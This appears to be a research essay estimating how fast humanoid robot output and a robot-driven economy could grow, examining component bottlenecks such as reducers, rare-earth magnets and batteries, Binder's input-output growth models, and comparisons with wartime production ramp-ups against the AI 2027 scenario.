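Powerful small motors need magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Most estimates are between 2 and 4.5 kg of these magnets per humanoid. Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that tracks these metals, puts the figure at about 4 kg for an advanced robot, and Argus' *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) gives 3.5–4 kg.

Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 years of current magnet output. One year's output would be enough for about 54 million humanoids. The 12 million a year in *AI 2027* would use 22% of current annual output, and Todd's billion a year would need almost 19 times as much as is made now.

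Alden instead calculates the limit by element. The light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium give a magnet its strength, and small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium help it withstand heat. He estimates that an average humanoid contains 0.92 kg of light rare earths, so world sales of 87 million kg would limit production to about 95 million robots a year. His figures for heavy rare earths imply about 57 grams per robot and a limit of about 82 million robots a year.

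Electric cars already use nearly a third of the heavy rare earths. Their motors run hotter than a robot's, so one car needs as much of these elements as 1.2 humanoids, although its magnets weigh less than half as much. The electric cars sold in 2025 used enough for 26 million humanoids.

Rare-earth magnet supply is a much tighter limit outside China than it is for the world as a whole. McKinsey estimates that China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. Since 2025 Chinese exporters have needed licences for some heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Musk has acknowledged that magnet supply has affected Optimus production.

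According to Alden, refiners outside China make enough light rare earths for 8.7 million humanoids a year, but almost no heavy rare earths, which are used in heat-resistant magnets. An American ramp-up could therefore run short of these magnets well before it reached a million robots a month. The United States probably couldn't rely on Chinese export licences in the arms race that *AI 2027* describes.

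Manufacturers could replace some of these magnets with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but the motors would be about 30% heavier for the same torque. Alden thinks ferrite magnets would probably work in most joints, though not in small ones such as those in the hands. Higher gearing would also reduce the need for magnets, but it would further strain the supply of reducers.

### Batteries, lithium and chips

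Lithium would become a problem only at much higher output. Todd's billion humanoids a year would need about 120% of the world battery output that Denain and Rivière estimate. Each robot's battery would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about a twenty-fifth of the capacity of an electric car's. A tenth as many robots would leave most of the supply for other buyers:

100 million robots × 2.4 kWh = 240 million kWh, or 12% of world battery output

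If robot batteries contain as much lithium per kilowatt-hour as the average battery, they would need the same percentages of the lithium that batteries use today. Giving each robot a second battery to use while the first one charges would double these percentages.

The estimate of world battery output is already out of date, because China alone made more than that in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate, a year's output would give about a billion robots one battery each. But lithium mines may not expand as quickly as battery plants have.

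The limit set by on-board chips is harder to calculate because chipmakers don't publish how many suitable boards they make. McKinsey says most humanoid makers use ready-made AI computers, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series. It says the main difficulty is combining these with dozens of joint controllers into a system that is fast and safe enough. Engineers have to solve that problem once for each design, whereas every robot needs its own set of gears.

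Chips could still run short in a large ramp-up. humanoid.guide puts semiconductors at about 5% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, which is about $1,500 for a robot with $30,000 of parts, the low end of McKinsey's range. Building twelve million robots a year would therefore take about $18 billion of chips annually at today's prices, and other AI companies would want some of the same production capacity.

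### Machine tools

A shortage of parts can turn into a shortage of the machines that make them, as it did in the aircraft industry in the Second World War. Twelve million humanoids a year would use 144 million strain-wave gears. Based on Harmonic Drive's 2021 budget, the equipment to make that many gears would cost roughly $7.4 billion. The American machine-tool industry produced $7.1 billion of machines in 2024, according to The Body Problem.

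The same essay reports that China's machine-tool output, relative to the size of its economy, is 6.5 times America's. China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's, so its output must be around $30 billion a year. China could supply $7.4 billion of general equipment over a year or two. Specialised grinding machines are more likely to run short, since American factories make only about $1.1 billion of precision grinders a year. The firms that build them would also have to expand before gear makers could.

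Machine tools use some of the same parts as robots, including ball screws, servo motors and encoders. In a fast ramp-up, a ball screw could go into a robot or into a machine that helps make more screws later. Putting every screw into robots would increase robot production this year but reduce it the next.

### Prices, other buyers and spare capacity

Component ceilings treat supply as fixed, which makes them too low because production can expand. They also assume that nobody else needs the parts, which makes them too high.

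Harmonic Drive sells most of its gears to makers of industrial robots, chip-making equipment and other machinery. If humanoid makers took all of them, companies would struggle to expand chip production or automate factories, including those that make parts for humanoids. In practice, then, fewer humanoids could be built than total gear output would allow.

Humanoid makers could outbid most other buyers for parts if their robots replaced workers. According to McKinsey, actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, which would be $12,000–18,000 for a robot with $30,000 of parts. If actuator prices doubled, a robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would have to work another 400–600 hours to pay for itself. That is less than four weeks of round-the-clock work, so buyers would probably still want it. High prices would also encourage suppliers to run night shifts and other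 firms to enter the market.

There is some spare capacity too. Harmonic Drive's sales were 20% higher in the year to March 2023 than in the latest year, so its plants can probably make more gears without new machines. A count of robot reducers also leaves out the gear-cutting and grinding machines that car gearbox makers own. McKinsey describes a large car-parts supplier that had no humanoid business and became a major actuator supplier in under two years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much capacity could switch this way, or of how many finished gears are in warehouses.

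### What would run out first

The table lists the inputs in rough order of scarcity. The doubling times show how long the supply of each input would take to double, based on the growth rates and plans described above.

| Input | Humanoids a year at which it binds | Time for supply to double |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000, or 170,000 with dexterous hands | about 2 years at the minimum expected growth; 7–11 months after a demand shock |
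| Strain-wave reducers | 400,000 to 1 million, or fewer with dexterous hands | 18–22 months at suppliers' past pace |
| Torque sensors and encoders | 1.25 million | no estimate |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | no estimate; thread grinding limits growth until about 2028 |
| Servo motors | 2.5–4.5 million | no estimate |
| Light rare earths refined outside China | 8.7 million | no estimate |
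| Magnets worldwide | 54 million | no estimate |
| Heavy rare earths worldwide | 82 million | no estimate |
| Batteries and their lithium | 800 million to 1 billion | about 18 months for Chinese battery cells |
| On-board chips | no estimate | no estimate |
| Machine tools | depends on how fast suppliers expand | no estimate |

Building twelve million humanoids a year would require 24 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. If output doubles by the start of 2028, suppliers would still have to increase it twelvefold. That would take about 26 to 39 months at the rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock. The race ending of *AI 2027* allows a year, so AI would have to make suppliers expand two to three times faster. The slowdown ending allows about five months, so AI would have to make them expand five to eight times faster.

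If the robots had hands like Optimus's, the race ending would need a speed-up of three to five times, close to the factor of five that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume for converting factories. If most of the million robots a month were vehicles and stationary machines, far fewer would need humanoid joints, and reducers might not be the main limit.

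## Economy-wide models of robots building robots

Gearbox makers can expand, and so can their machine-tool suppliers and the steel mills that supply those firms. Economy-wide models estimate how fast the whole chain could grow if machines provided the labour. In Binder's model, the most detailed so far, physical output eventually doubles about once a year, but electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time.

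Forethought has made two simpler estimates of how long the stock of robots would initially take to double. One compares the value of manufacturers' buildings and machines with their value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases. The buildings and machines are worth about two years of value added, and after adjustments Forethought puts the doubling time at about one year.

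Its note gives the sums in billions of dollars, which must be a mistake for trillions. American manufacturers added about $2.2 trillion of value in 2017, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or about $4.4 trillion over two years. That is a plausible share of the $27 trillion of private plant and equipment that *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series, takes from the same agency's data.

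Two years is strictly the time factories would need to produce their own value once. If every new machine were put to use immediately, the stock would grow at 50% a year and double in 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.5), or a little longer after replacing worn-out machines. A bigger problem with the two-year figure is that it leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that manufacturers would need to copy themselves. Manufacturers would take about 12 years to reproduce the whole $27 trillion. The right figure is somewhere in between, because a robot economy would need more power stations but not more shopping centres.

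Forethought's other estimate compares what a robot earns with what it costs. A robot would earn enough to buy a copy of itself in about five months, or about a year if factory costs are included. Shulman also corrected for factory costs, but his correction was tenfold, and he expected savings to cancel it. If a robot earns $30 an hour around the clock, as Binder assumes, a five-month payback implies that it costs about $110,000, which is a fairly cautious starting point. But the method assumes that robots keep earning human wages, and those wages would fall once there were many robots.

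### Input-output tables

Binder's model draws on input-output tables, the official records of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Nathan and Kuznets had taken a similar approach to the American war programmes in 1942.

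The Census Bureau surveys American firms every five years, and the latest full set of tables covers 2017. Binder uses 398 industries and builds the model in five steps:

1. The tables give the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
2. Separate records of buildings and equipment give the capital that each industry needs per dollar of annual output. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to the $27 trillion that private firms own.
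3. Capital wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%.
4. Robots and computers replace all workers. A $30,000 robot body does the manual work of about four people, since it can work all week. Every worker, manual or not, also needs some computing, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment covers about 130 people.
5. Whatever is left after materials and replacements goes into new capital, in the proportions that let every industry grow at the same rate.

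For each product, the accounts have to balance:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the highest growth rate at which all the accounts still balance when consumption is set to zero.

### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy makes only machinery and steel, and machinery is its only capital. Each dollar of machinery takes 40 cents of steel to make. A plant needs $1 of installed machinery to make $1 of machinery a year, while a mill needs $2.50 to make $1 of steel. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. To make $100 billion of machinery, the economy needs $40 billion of steel:

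installed machinery = 100 + 2.5 × 40 = $200 billion

wear = 10% × 200 = $20 billion a year

left for growth = 100 − 20 = $80 billion a year

growth rate = 80 ÷ 200 = 40% a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years

At this mix of 100 to 40, no plant sits idle and both industries can keep growing at 40%. Now suppose that $150 billion of the same machinery is in steel mills and only $50 billion is in machinery plants. The plants make $50 billion of machinery and need $20 billion of steel, so two-thirds of the mills' capacity sits idle. After subtracting wear, $30 billion of the new machinery is left, and the economy grows at 15% until it has built more machinery plants. Neither industry can grow faster than 40% for long, because it would run out of what the other makes.

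The real calculation does this for 398 industries at once. A theorem about tables of positive numbers guarantees that only one mix of industries can sustain the highest rate.

Growth depends heavily on how many hours plants run. If plants in the example ran twice as many hours, the same output would need only $100 billion of machinery, growth would rise to 90% and the doubling time would fall to about nine months.

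### How fast the American tables allow

Binder uses three main levels of operation: plants as firms run them now, "emergency" running (around the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance), and a theoretical maximum in which no plant ever stops. He expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two. Each row of the table adds to the row above. The doubling times are in years and are for the output of the whole economy.

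| Included in the calculation | Current hours | Emergency running | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots and data centres have little effect on growth because they are a small part of what such an economy produces. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, up from 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time under emergency running would rise from 0.88 to 1.5 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with those figures.

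The model's estimate of computing costs could be off by even more than that, because it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that amount span a factor of 10,000. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expected those costs to fall quickly.

The result isn't specific to the United States. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries and assuming free labour, Binder gets an average doubling time of 1.3 years. The longest is Germany's, at 1.8 years. He leaves out Ireland, where multinationals' accounting distorts the figures, and Britain, whose capital data look wrong. He found no reliable tables for China but expects it would grow somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

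### Lags, oil and consumption

A construction lag slows growth because capital sits idle in half-built factories while the rest of the economy grows. In the two-industry example, a half-year lag between making a machine and using it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 to about 2.1 years. Binder's table uses average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average lag is only about half the construction time because builders install some materials just before they finish, so six months corresponds to a project of about a year.

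That may be optimistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites the 168 days that Tesla took to build its Shanghai plant, but the plant took up to two years to reach a high production rate. But longer lags have a modest effect once the economy is growing steadily. With average waits of two years for buildings and half a year for equipment, the doubling time under emergency running is still about 1.5 years, before allowing for mining or consumption.

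Mining has even less effect, except for oil and gas. Copper miners already dig ore that is only about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times the size of today's, they would need roughly three times as much capital per tonne. But mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer metal ores would add only about a week to the doubling time. Manufacturers could also use aluminium instead of copper for most wiring.

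Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would, however, use up most oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, the doubling time under emergency running would rise from 0.88 years to 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 1.4 years with nuclear power. The table's figure of 1.0 years accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling, so it understates how much a full switch would slow growth. A reader also pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed.

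Consumption has the largest effect. For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard formula from economics for how fast people would choose to grow:

chosen growth rate = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the discount rate is close to zero, people reinvest a share of about 1 ÷ η. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average answer for η was 1.35, at which people would reinvest about 74%.

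People who fear a war or a catastrophe might prefer to spend more now, but rivalry between countries would encourage them to reinvest. If two countries start out equal and can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, the one that reinvests all its output will produce about twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

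### Getting there from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many homes, shops and offices for that mix, just as the economy in the example had too many steel mills.

Binder first works out the delay with a simple formula. Suppose investors put a fixed share of today's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when that sector produces as much as the old economy does. This takes

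t = ln(1 + g × v ÷ s) ÷ g

where g is the von Neumann rate, v is the capital needed per unit of annual output and s is the share of output invested. With g = 0.6 and v = 3 as round numbers, investing 13% of output gives 4.5 years:

ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 0.13) ÷ 0.6 = ln(14.8) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.5

The 13% is roughly what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. If investors put in only 0.1%, the wait rises to 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the wait because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

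Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner chooses what to build at every moment, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. The planner first builds up the industries that are scarce relative to the mix of industries that would grow fastest, so machinery and metals double within months. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to grow because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

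| Version of the model | Utilities output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours, free labour | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Current hours, robots and computing at cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency running, robots and computing at cost | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| The same, with a half-year lag and half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | – |

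The first doubling is always the slowest. In the last row it takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, because by then the economy has far more machinery plants. Lags also matter more during the first doubling than in steady growth. A one-year lag raises the time to the first doubling from 2.4 to 5.6 years, even if people save as much as the planner wants. With both a one-year lag and a 30% savings rate, it takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% makes no difference, since money no longer limits growth.

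The 2.4-year figure is probably also too optimistic because the model assumes that automation is mature from the start. The first robots would be far too few to staff night shifts in every plant, though people might work those shifts at first, as they did in the Second World War. Binder expects such start-up problems to add time, but he also expects firms to save some time by beginning to shift towards automation before AI can do everything.

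### Why converting factories barely helps

*AI 2027* gets its speed from converting car plants, and Binder's model tests a version of this for the whole economy by letting the planner tear down any of the roughly $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment and use the pieces elsewhere. Even if the planner could recover everything at full value, which is unrealistic, this would bring the first doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. Much of the capital is in housing, which is little use for making machines, and most of the rest produces things that people still need. Giving up new cars and other durable goods for a while would free very little, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

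This doesn't contradict the scenarios, which convert factories to raise the output of one product. A country could make a million robots a month long before its economy doubled. The car industry accounts for under 2% of American output, so a planner could switch a tenth of it to making robots without noticeably affecting the electricity supply. At the 1 kilowatt per robot that Binder assumes, running 12 million robots would take about 12 gigawatts, as much as a dozen large power stations produce.

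In the model's emergency-running version, the robot stock passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8. If the stock is doubling every year when it passes 20 million, it is growing by about 14 million robots a year, slightly more than the million a month in *AI 2027*. So the model reaches that rate about four years after full automation, whereas *AI 2027* reaches it within about a year of superintelligence.

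But this is the number of robots the planner chooses to build, and factories might be able to make far more. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots cost $600 billion, which spread over four years is less than 1% of American output a year. Since each robot does the work of about four people, they would replace about 80 million workers. The planner has little reason to build more robots until there are machines and power stations for them to work with.

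Binder notes that his robot numbers are broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's forecast of 5–15 million a year by 2030. This similarity only weakly supports his numbers for the early years, because his model has no separate industry for robot gearboxes and so can't show whether gearboxes would run short.

### Older methods and cheaper machines

The calculations so far assume that robots would use the same production methods as American industry did in 2017. Those methods make sense when workers are expensive and interest rates are low. With cheap robot labour and an economy that doubles every year, other methods would be better, and Binder has tried to estimate how much faster the economy could grow with them.

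He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Given the lags he thinks AI could achieve, this cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5. Three other changes are less certain. AI could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Firms could buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be many times larger within a few years. They could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines. Together, the four changes cut the doubling time to about 6.5 months.

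Older production methods could shorten the doubling time further. The growth rate that American methods could support has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needs far more workers but less equipment per tonne than a modern one, which is an advantage if robots do the work. Binder lets each industry use the best methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, where the products are similar enough to compare. In the most favourable version, which also includes several of the other changes, the economy doubles in 4.5 to 5 months.

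His central range is four to eight months. The lower end depends on several uncertain gains working together, and only 97 of the 398 industries make products that he could compare across the decades. Reoptimising would also take time, because someone would have to design 1947-style plants for robots and make the equipment for them. These methods would therefore shorten the second or third doubling more than the first.

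### Energy

Binder also calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce its own replacement, counting everything its suppliers use. No economy can keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry allows. The table assumes emergency running and leaves out the capital that only human workers need.

| Industry | Time to replace itself, today's energy | Time to replace itself, all-electric with solar |
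|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Whole economy, doubling time of output | 7 months | 17 months |

Energy limits growth most in both cases, and much more so with solar power. A gas-fired power station takes little material and energy to build but needs fuel, whereas a solar farm takes a lot of both before it produces anything. If energy were free, the economy that uses today's energy sources would double in about 5.5 months instead of 7. Machine tools and steel would then be the main limits on growth.

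Much faster energy growth may be physically possible. Today's solar panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years, and much of their weight protects them. Binder sketches a far lighter system that lasts one year and includes storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines. In about ten days, it would produce the energy needed to build another one. Once factories and delays are included, it could double roughly every 16 days. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale, and Binder worked it out with help from an AI model. It also would not let robots double in weeks, because motors, chips and gearboxes have much longer supply chains. The design is evidence about later stages of growth, after AI has had time to redesign the energy industry.

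### What 398 industries can hide

According to the forum post introducing Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The likelihood depends heavily on factors the model leaves out.

Even a model with 398 industries is too coarse to show a shortage of a single part. Because it measures machinery in dollars, it treats $1 billion of farm equipment and $1 billion of precision gearboxes as much the same thing. The capital data are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad industries. The model therefore assigns a gearbox factory the average equipment needs of its whole sector, however many grinding machines the factory uses.

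One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced computer chips every year with today's technology could be hard, and that this might become the main limit after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, and that an economy can make up for long delivery times by building a larger chip industry. But he had not looked at chips in detail, and he conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and that firms could make more of the older kinds.

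His reply is convincing for the long run, because a small industry can usually grow faster than a large one if investors give it priority, as American bomber plants did. It is less convincing for the first two or three years, when the firms that make chip equipment or gear grinders are still small and take a long time to train workers. A shortage of their products would delay the robots and everything the robots were going to build. The transition model is therefore best read as a lower limit on how long the first doubling takes with today's methods.

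### Tasks that machines can't do

The model also assumes that machines can do every job in production, which economists who expect slower growth often doubt. Jones and Tonetti treat production as many tasks, each of which a firm can give to people or machines. Some tasks are weak links. If nobody can speed them up, faster machines elsewhere add little to total output.

Jones and Tonetti test the idea on American data from 1950 to 2023. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people across the industries they study. But they calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth in private business (the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain) would have been 87% lower. Because most of the gains came from giving machines new tasks, robots that could do most factory work, but not the fiddly parts, might raise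 output much less than one would expect from their number.

Binder replies that people could move to the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that work, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. That is more than four doublings, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. If humans still had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

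The reply is weaker if the hard tasks are concentrated in the industries that have to grow most. One example is fine assembly in robot manufacturing, and training people to do it would take time.

Some economists accept the basic result. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if humans still did the research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough. Economists therefore disagree mostly about whether automation will be complete. *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen.

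### Planners, buyers and governments

No real economy has a planner who knows what every industry will need years ahead. Mistakes like America's wartime aluminium forecasts or China's surplus solar plants would slow the transition, because machine tools placed in the wrong factories would be unavailable to make more machine tools.

Binder expects high profits to shift resources in much the same way as the model's planner does. Investors would outbid others for machinery and construction workers, and idle factories would reopen. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. This is plausible for ordinary capital goods, but it would be politically awkward. Consumption never falls below today's level in the model, but in a real boom some people could no longer afford a car or a new house.

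Other readers asked who would buy so much, and one wondered who would want a new car every other day. Another replied that factories could keep expanding without consumers, for example to supply an arms race. The first objected that this takes a very particular future for granted. The worry about demand seems misplaced for the first few doublings, because Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Beyond that, continued growth would depend much more on what governments and the owners of the machines wanted.

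Regulation and slow adoption could hold back growth from the start. Binder argues that they would only delay an industrial explosion, because growth would move to whichever state or country allowed it. He considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work. That is reasonable if the question is whether an explosion ever happens, but a delay of that length matters for how fast production ramps up after AI arrives. It is as long as his whole first doubling, and several times as long as *AI 2027* allows for reaching a million robots a month.

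## Judgements and forecasts of how far AI could beat the historical pace

To reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, production would have to grow about four times as fast as American fighter production did in the Second World War. At a steady annual multiplier, the 60-fold rise from 200,000 robots a year takes

years = ln(60) ÷ ln(annual multiplier)

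fighters: 4.09 ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 4.0 years

synthetic rubber: 4.09 ÷ ln(4.65) ≈ 2.7 years

The race ending allows one year, so these figures are also the speed-ups it requires. Production would have to ramp up 6.3 times as fast as Soviet tank production did, and 7.7 times as fast as recent American and European shell production. The slowdown ending allows about half as long, so it requires speed-ups about twice as large.

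A higher starting point would lower these factors. If factories were already making a million robots a year, the required speed-up over fighter production would be 2.4. With the original 200,000 a year and the official fighter deliveries for 1942, which rose 2.4-fold, the factor is 4.7.

The next table shows how many robots a year factories would be making at the end of 2028, starting from 200,000 a year earlier.

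| Speed-up over fighter production | Robots a year, end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| none | 560,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 4.4 million |
| 4 | 12 million |
| 5 | 34 million |
| 10 | 5.9 billion |

The speed-up of five that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume is more than enough to reach a million robots a month. Without it, output would be less than a twentieth of what they describe, so that figure depends mostly on this one assumption. Small differences in the factor change output greatly because it multiplies the growth rate. The last row extends the arithmetic to an unachievable output, since no supply chain could provide parts for 65 times as many robots as the world makes cars.

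### Where the guesses come from

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their factor of five takes bottlenecks into account, but they show no calculation. In the race ending, the AI thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so its copies experience a century in six months. The much lower factor of five presumably allows for physical work and other delays. They expect some things outside the computer to speed up less than others. New medicines, for example, still pass through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

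Todd gives two reasons for his guess of a 2- to 10-fold speed-up. AI good enough to control robots would probably come with other AI that could manage factory construction, and the first humanoids could work around the clock building more factories. He later told a commenter that robot labour might not matter much at first, because there are already plenty of human workers. The early speed-up therefore has to come mostly from better management.

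*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, commented on Todd's estimate with a bolder guess that output could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Even without AI, he expected that a war-like effort would raise output roughly tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. He thought superintelligence would cut those five years to one.

This baseline is much too fast, since even heavy-bomber output grew only fourfold a year on average. At the fighter rate, the same rise takes about 11 years, so achieving it in one year would require an 11-fold speed-up. Todd replied that the wartime plants hadn't quite achieved tenfold growth, but he found another fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible. The people making these judgements had discussed the question with each other, so their agreement on a factor near five is weak evidence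 for it.

Another participant in the discussion argued that five times human speed should be the lower bound, at least if superintelligence is involved at every level. Physics and biology would then set the upper bound, since a superintelligence might find a faster way to make things than factories. That is possible, but such a method would make the records of aircraft and car plants irrelevant, and it would not show that those plants could grow five times faster.

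### AI-directed workers

The only one of these judgements with separate estimates for its parts is Forethought's tenfold gain in output from AI-directed human labour.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average; American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | 3 | top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
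| More manual workers | 2 | office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. A top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers, in which case multiplying counts the same gain twice. It may also owe part of its lead to newer machines, which AI could not immediately give to every other firm. Extra workers also need machines and materials. They could use existing machines on night shifts, but only if suppliers add shifts too.

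A tenfold rise in output is a one-off gain of a little over three doublings, not a tenfold increase in the growth rate, and *AI 2027* requires nearly six doublings. Part of the gain comes from extra workers, which the wartime growth rates already reflect, because the American aircraft industry expanded its workforce sixteenfold in four years. Without the extra workers, Forethought's gain is sixfold. If robot makers and their suppliers achieved all of that during 2028, output would still have to rise tenfold through ordinary expansion, which would take 2.2 years at the fighter rate. That expansion would therefore have to be 2.2 times as fast as the fighter rate, instead of four times. If AI direction only doubled output, it would have to be 3.3 times as fast.

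Even Timothy Lee, a journalist who doubts that AI will soon manage without people, says in the Asterisk interview that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he doesn't expect them to put up with it. Forethought also says that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. In *AI 2027*, workers accept being directed by AI in return for very high pay.

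### Which steps could shrink

AI could probably speed up design and scheduling the most. A superintelligence might need only days for the drawings that took Ford's engineers months at Willow Run. It could update the schedule whenever a delivery was late, and it could shorten training by showing each new worker what to do. When a line stopped, it could look for the fault by comparing records from every machine in the plant, and then from every similar plant.

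Other steps take time even when everyone knows what to do. A grinder has to cut a trial gear before anyone can measure it. Concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and heavy machines often travel by sea. If a machine-tool maker has a year's backlog of orders, AI could decide which customers need their machines most, but serving one customer sooner delays another until the maker expands.

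Endurance tests are also hard to shorten. Testing 1,000 robots for six weeks gives about a million hours of operation, but no robot has run for more than six weeks, so engineers could miss a joint that starts to fail after a year. They can run robots under heavier loads to wear them out sooner, but then they have to judge whether the parts fail the same way they would in normal use.

These slow steps limit the total speed-up, however quickly AI does everything else. Suppose that a project takes 20 months and that AI can do half of the work ten times faster but can't shorten the other half. The first ten months shrink to one and the other ten remain:

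total speed-up = 20 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 1.8

Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. If robot production ramped up 1.8 times as fast as fighter production did, it would reach about 1.3 million robots a year at the end of 2028 and a million a month in early 2030.

If AI could make some steps take a tenth as long, those steps would have to account for 83% of the original time for the project to finish four times as fast, and 89% for it to finish five times as fast. Nobody has measured this share for a robot factory.

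Tesla's conversion at Fremont gives a rough idea of how much AI could speed up a factory conversion. The first robots come almost nine months after the announcement, and full output takes at least another year. If AI could cut that year of debugging tenfold but not shorten the first nine months, the conversion would take about 10 months instead of 21, making it about twice as fast. If AI also halved the first nine months, the conversion would be 3.7 times as fast. Both cases are generous in cutting the whole year tenfold, because Tesla also has to create a supply chain during that time.

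The arithmetic assumes that the steps happen one after another. A good planner could start some slow steps earlier, such as by ordering machine tools months before anyone needed them. Planning ahead would help less in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives only months before the boom and nobody has placed the orders in advance.

Forethought also expects faster construction to cost more. For robots to double in number in five months, firms would have to build factories in weeks rather than the usual one to two years. Forethought calls this a 50-fold speed-up, and expects it to bring "very large cost penalties" and probably require new technology. It expects little penalty if the robots double every two years. Fifty seems too high, since it would mean building a factory in one or two weeks. But building one in two months would still require a speed-up of 6 to 12 times, which is above the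 factor in *AI 2027*.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Fault-finding would be slower if AI lacked experienced workers' knowledge. In Asterisk, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular defect.

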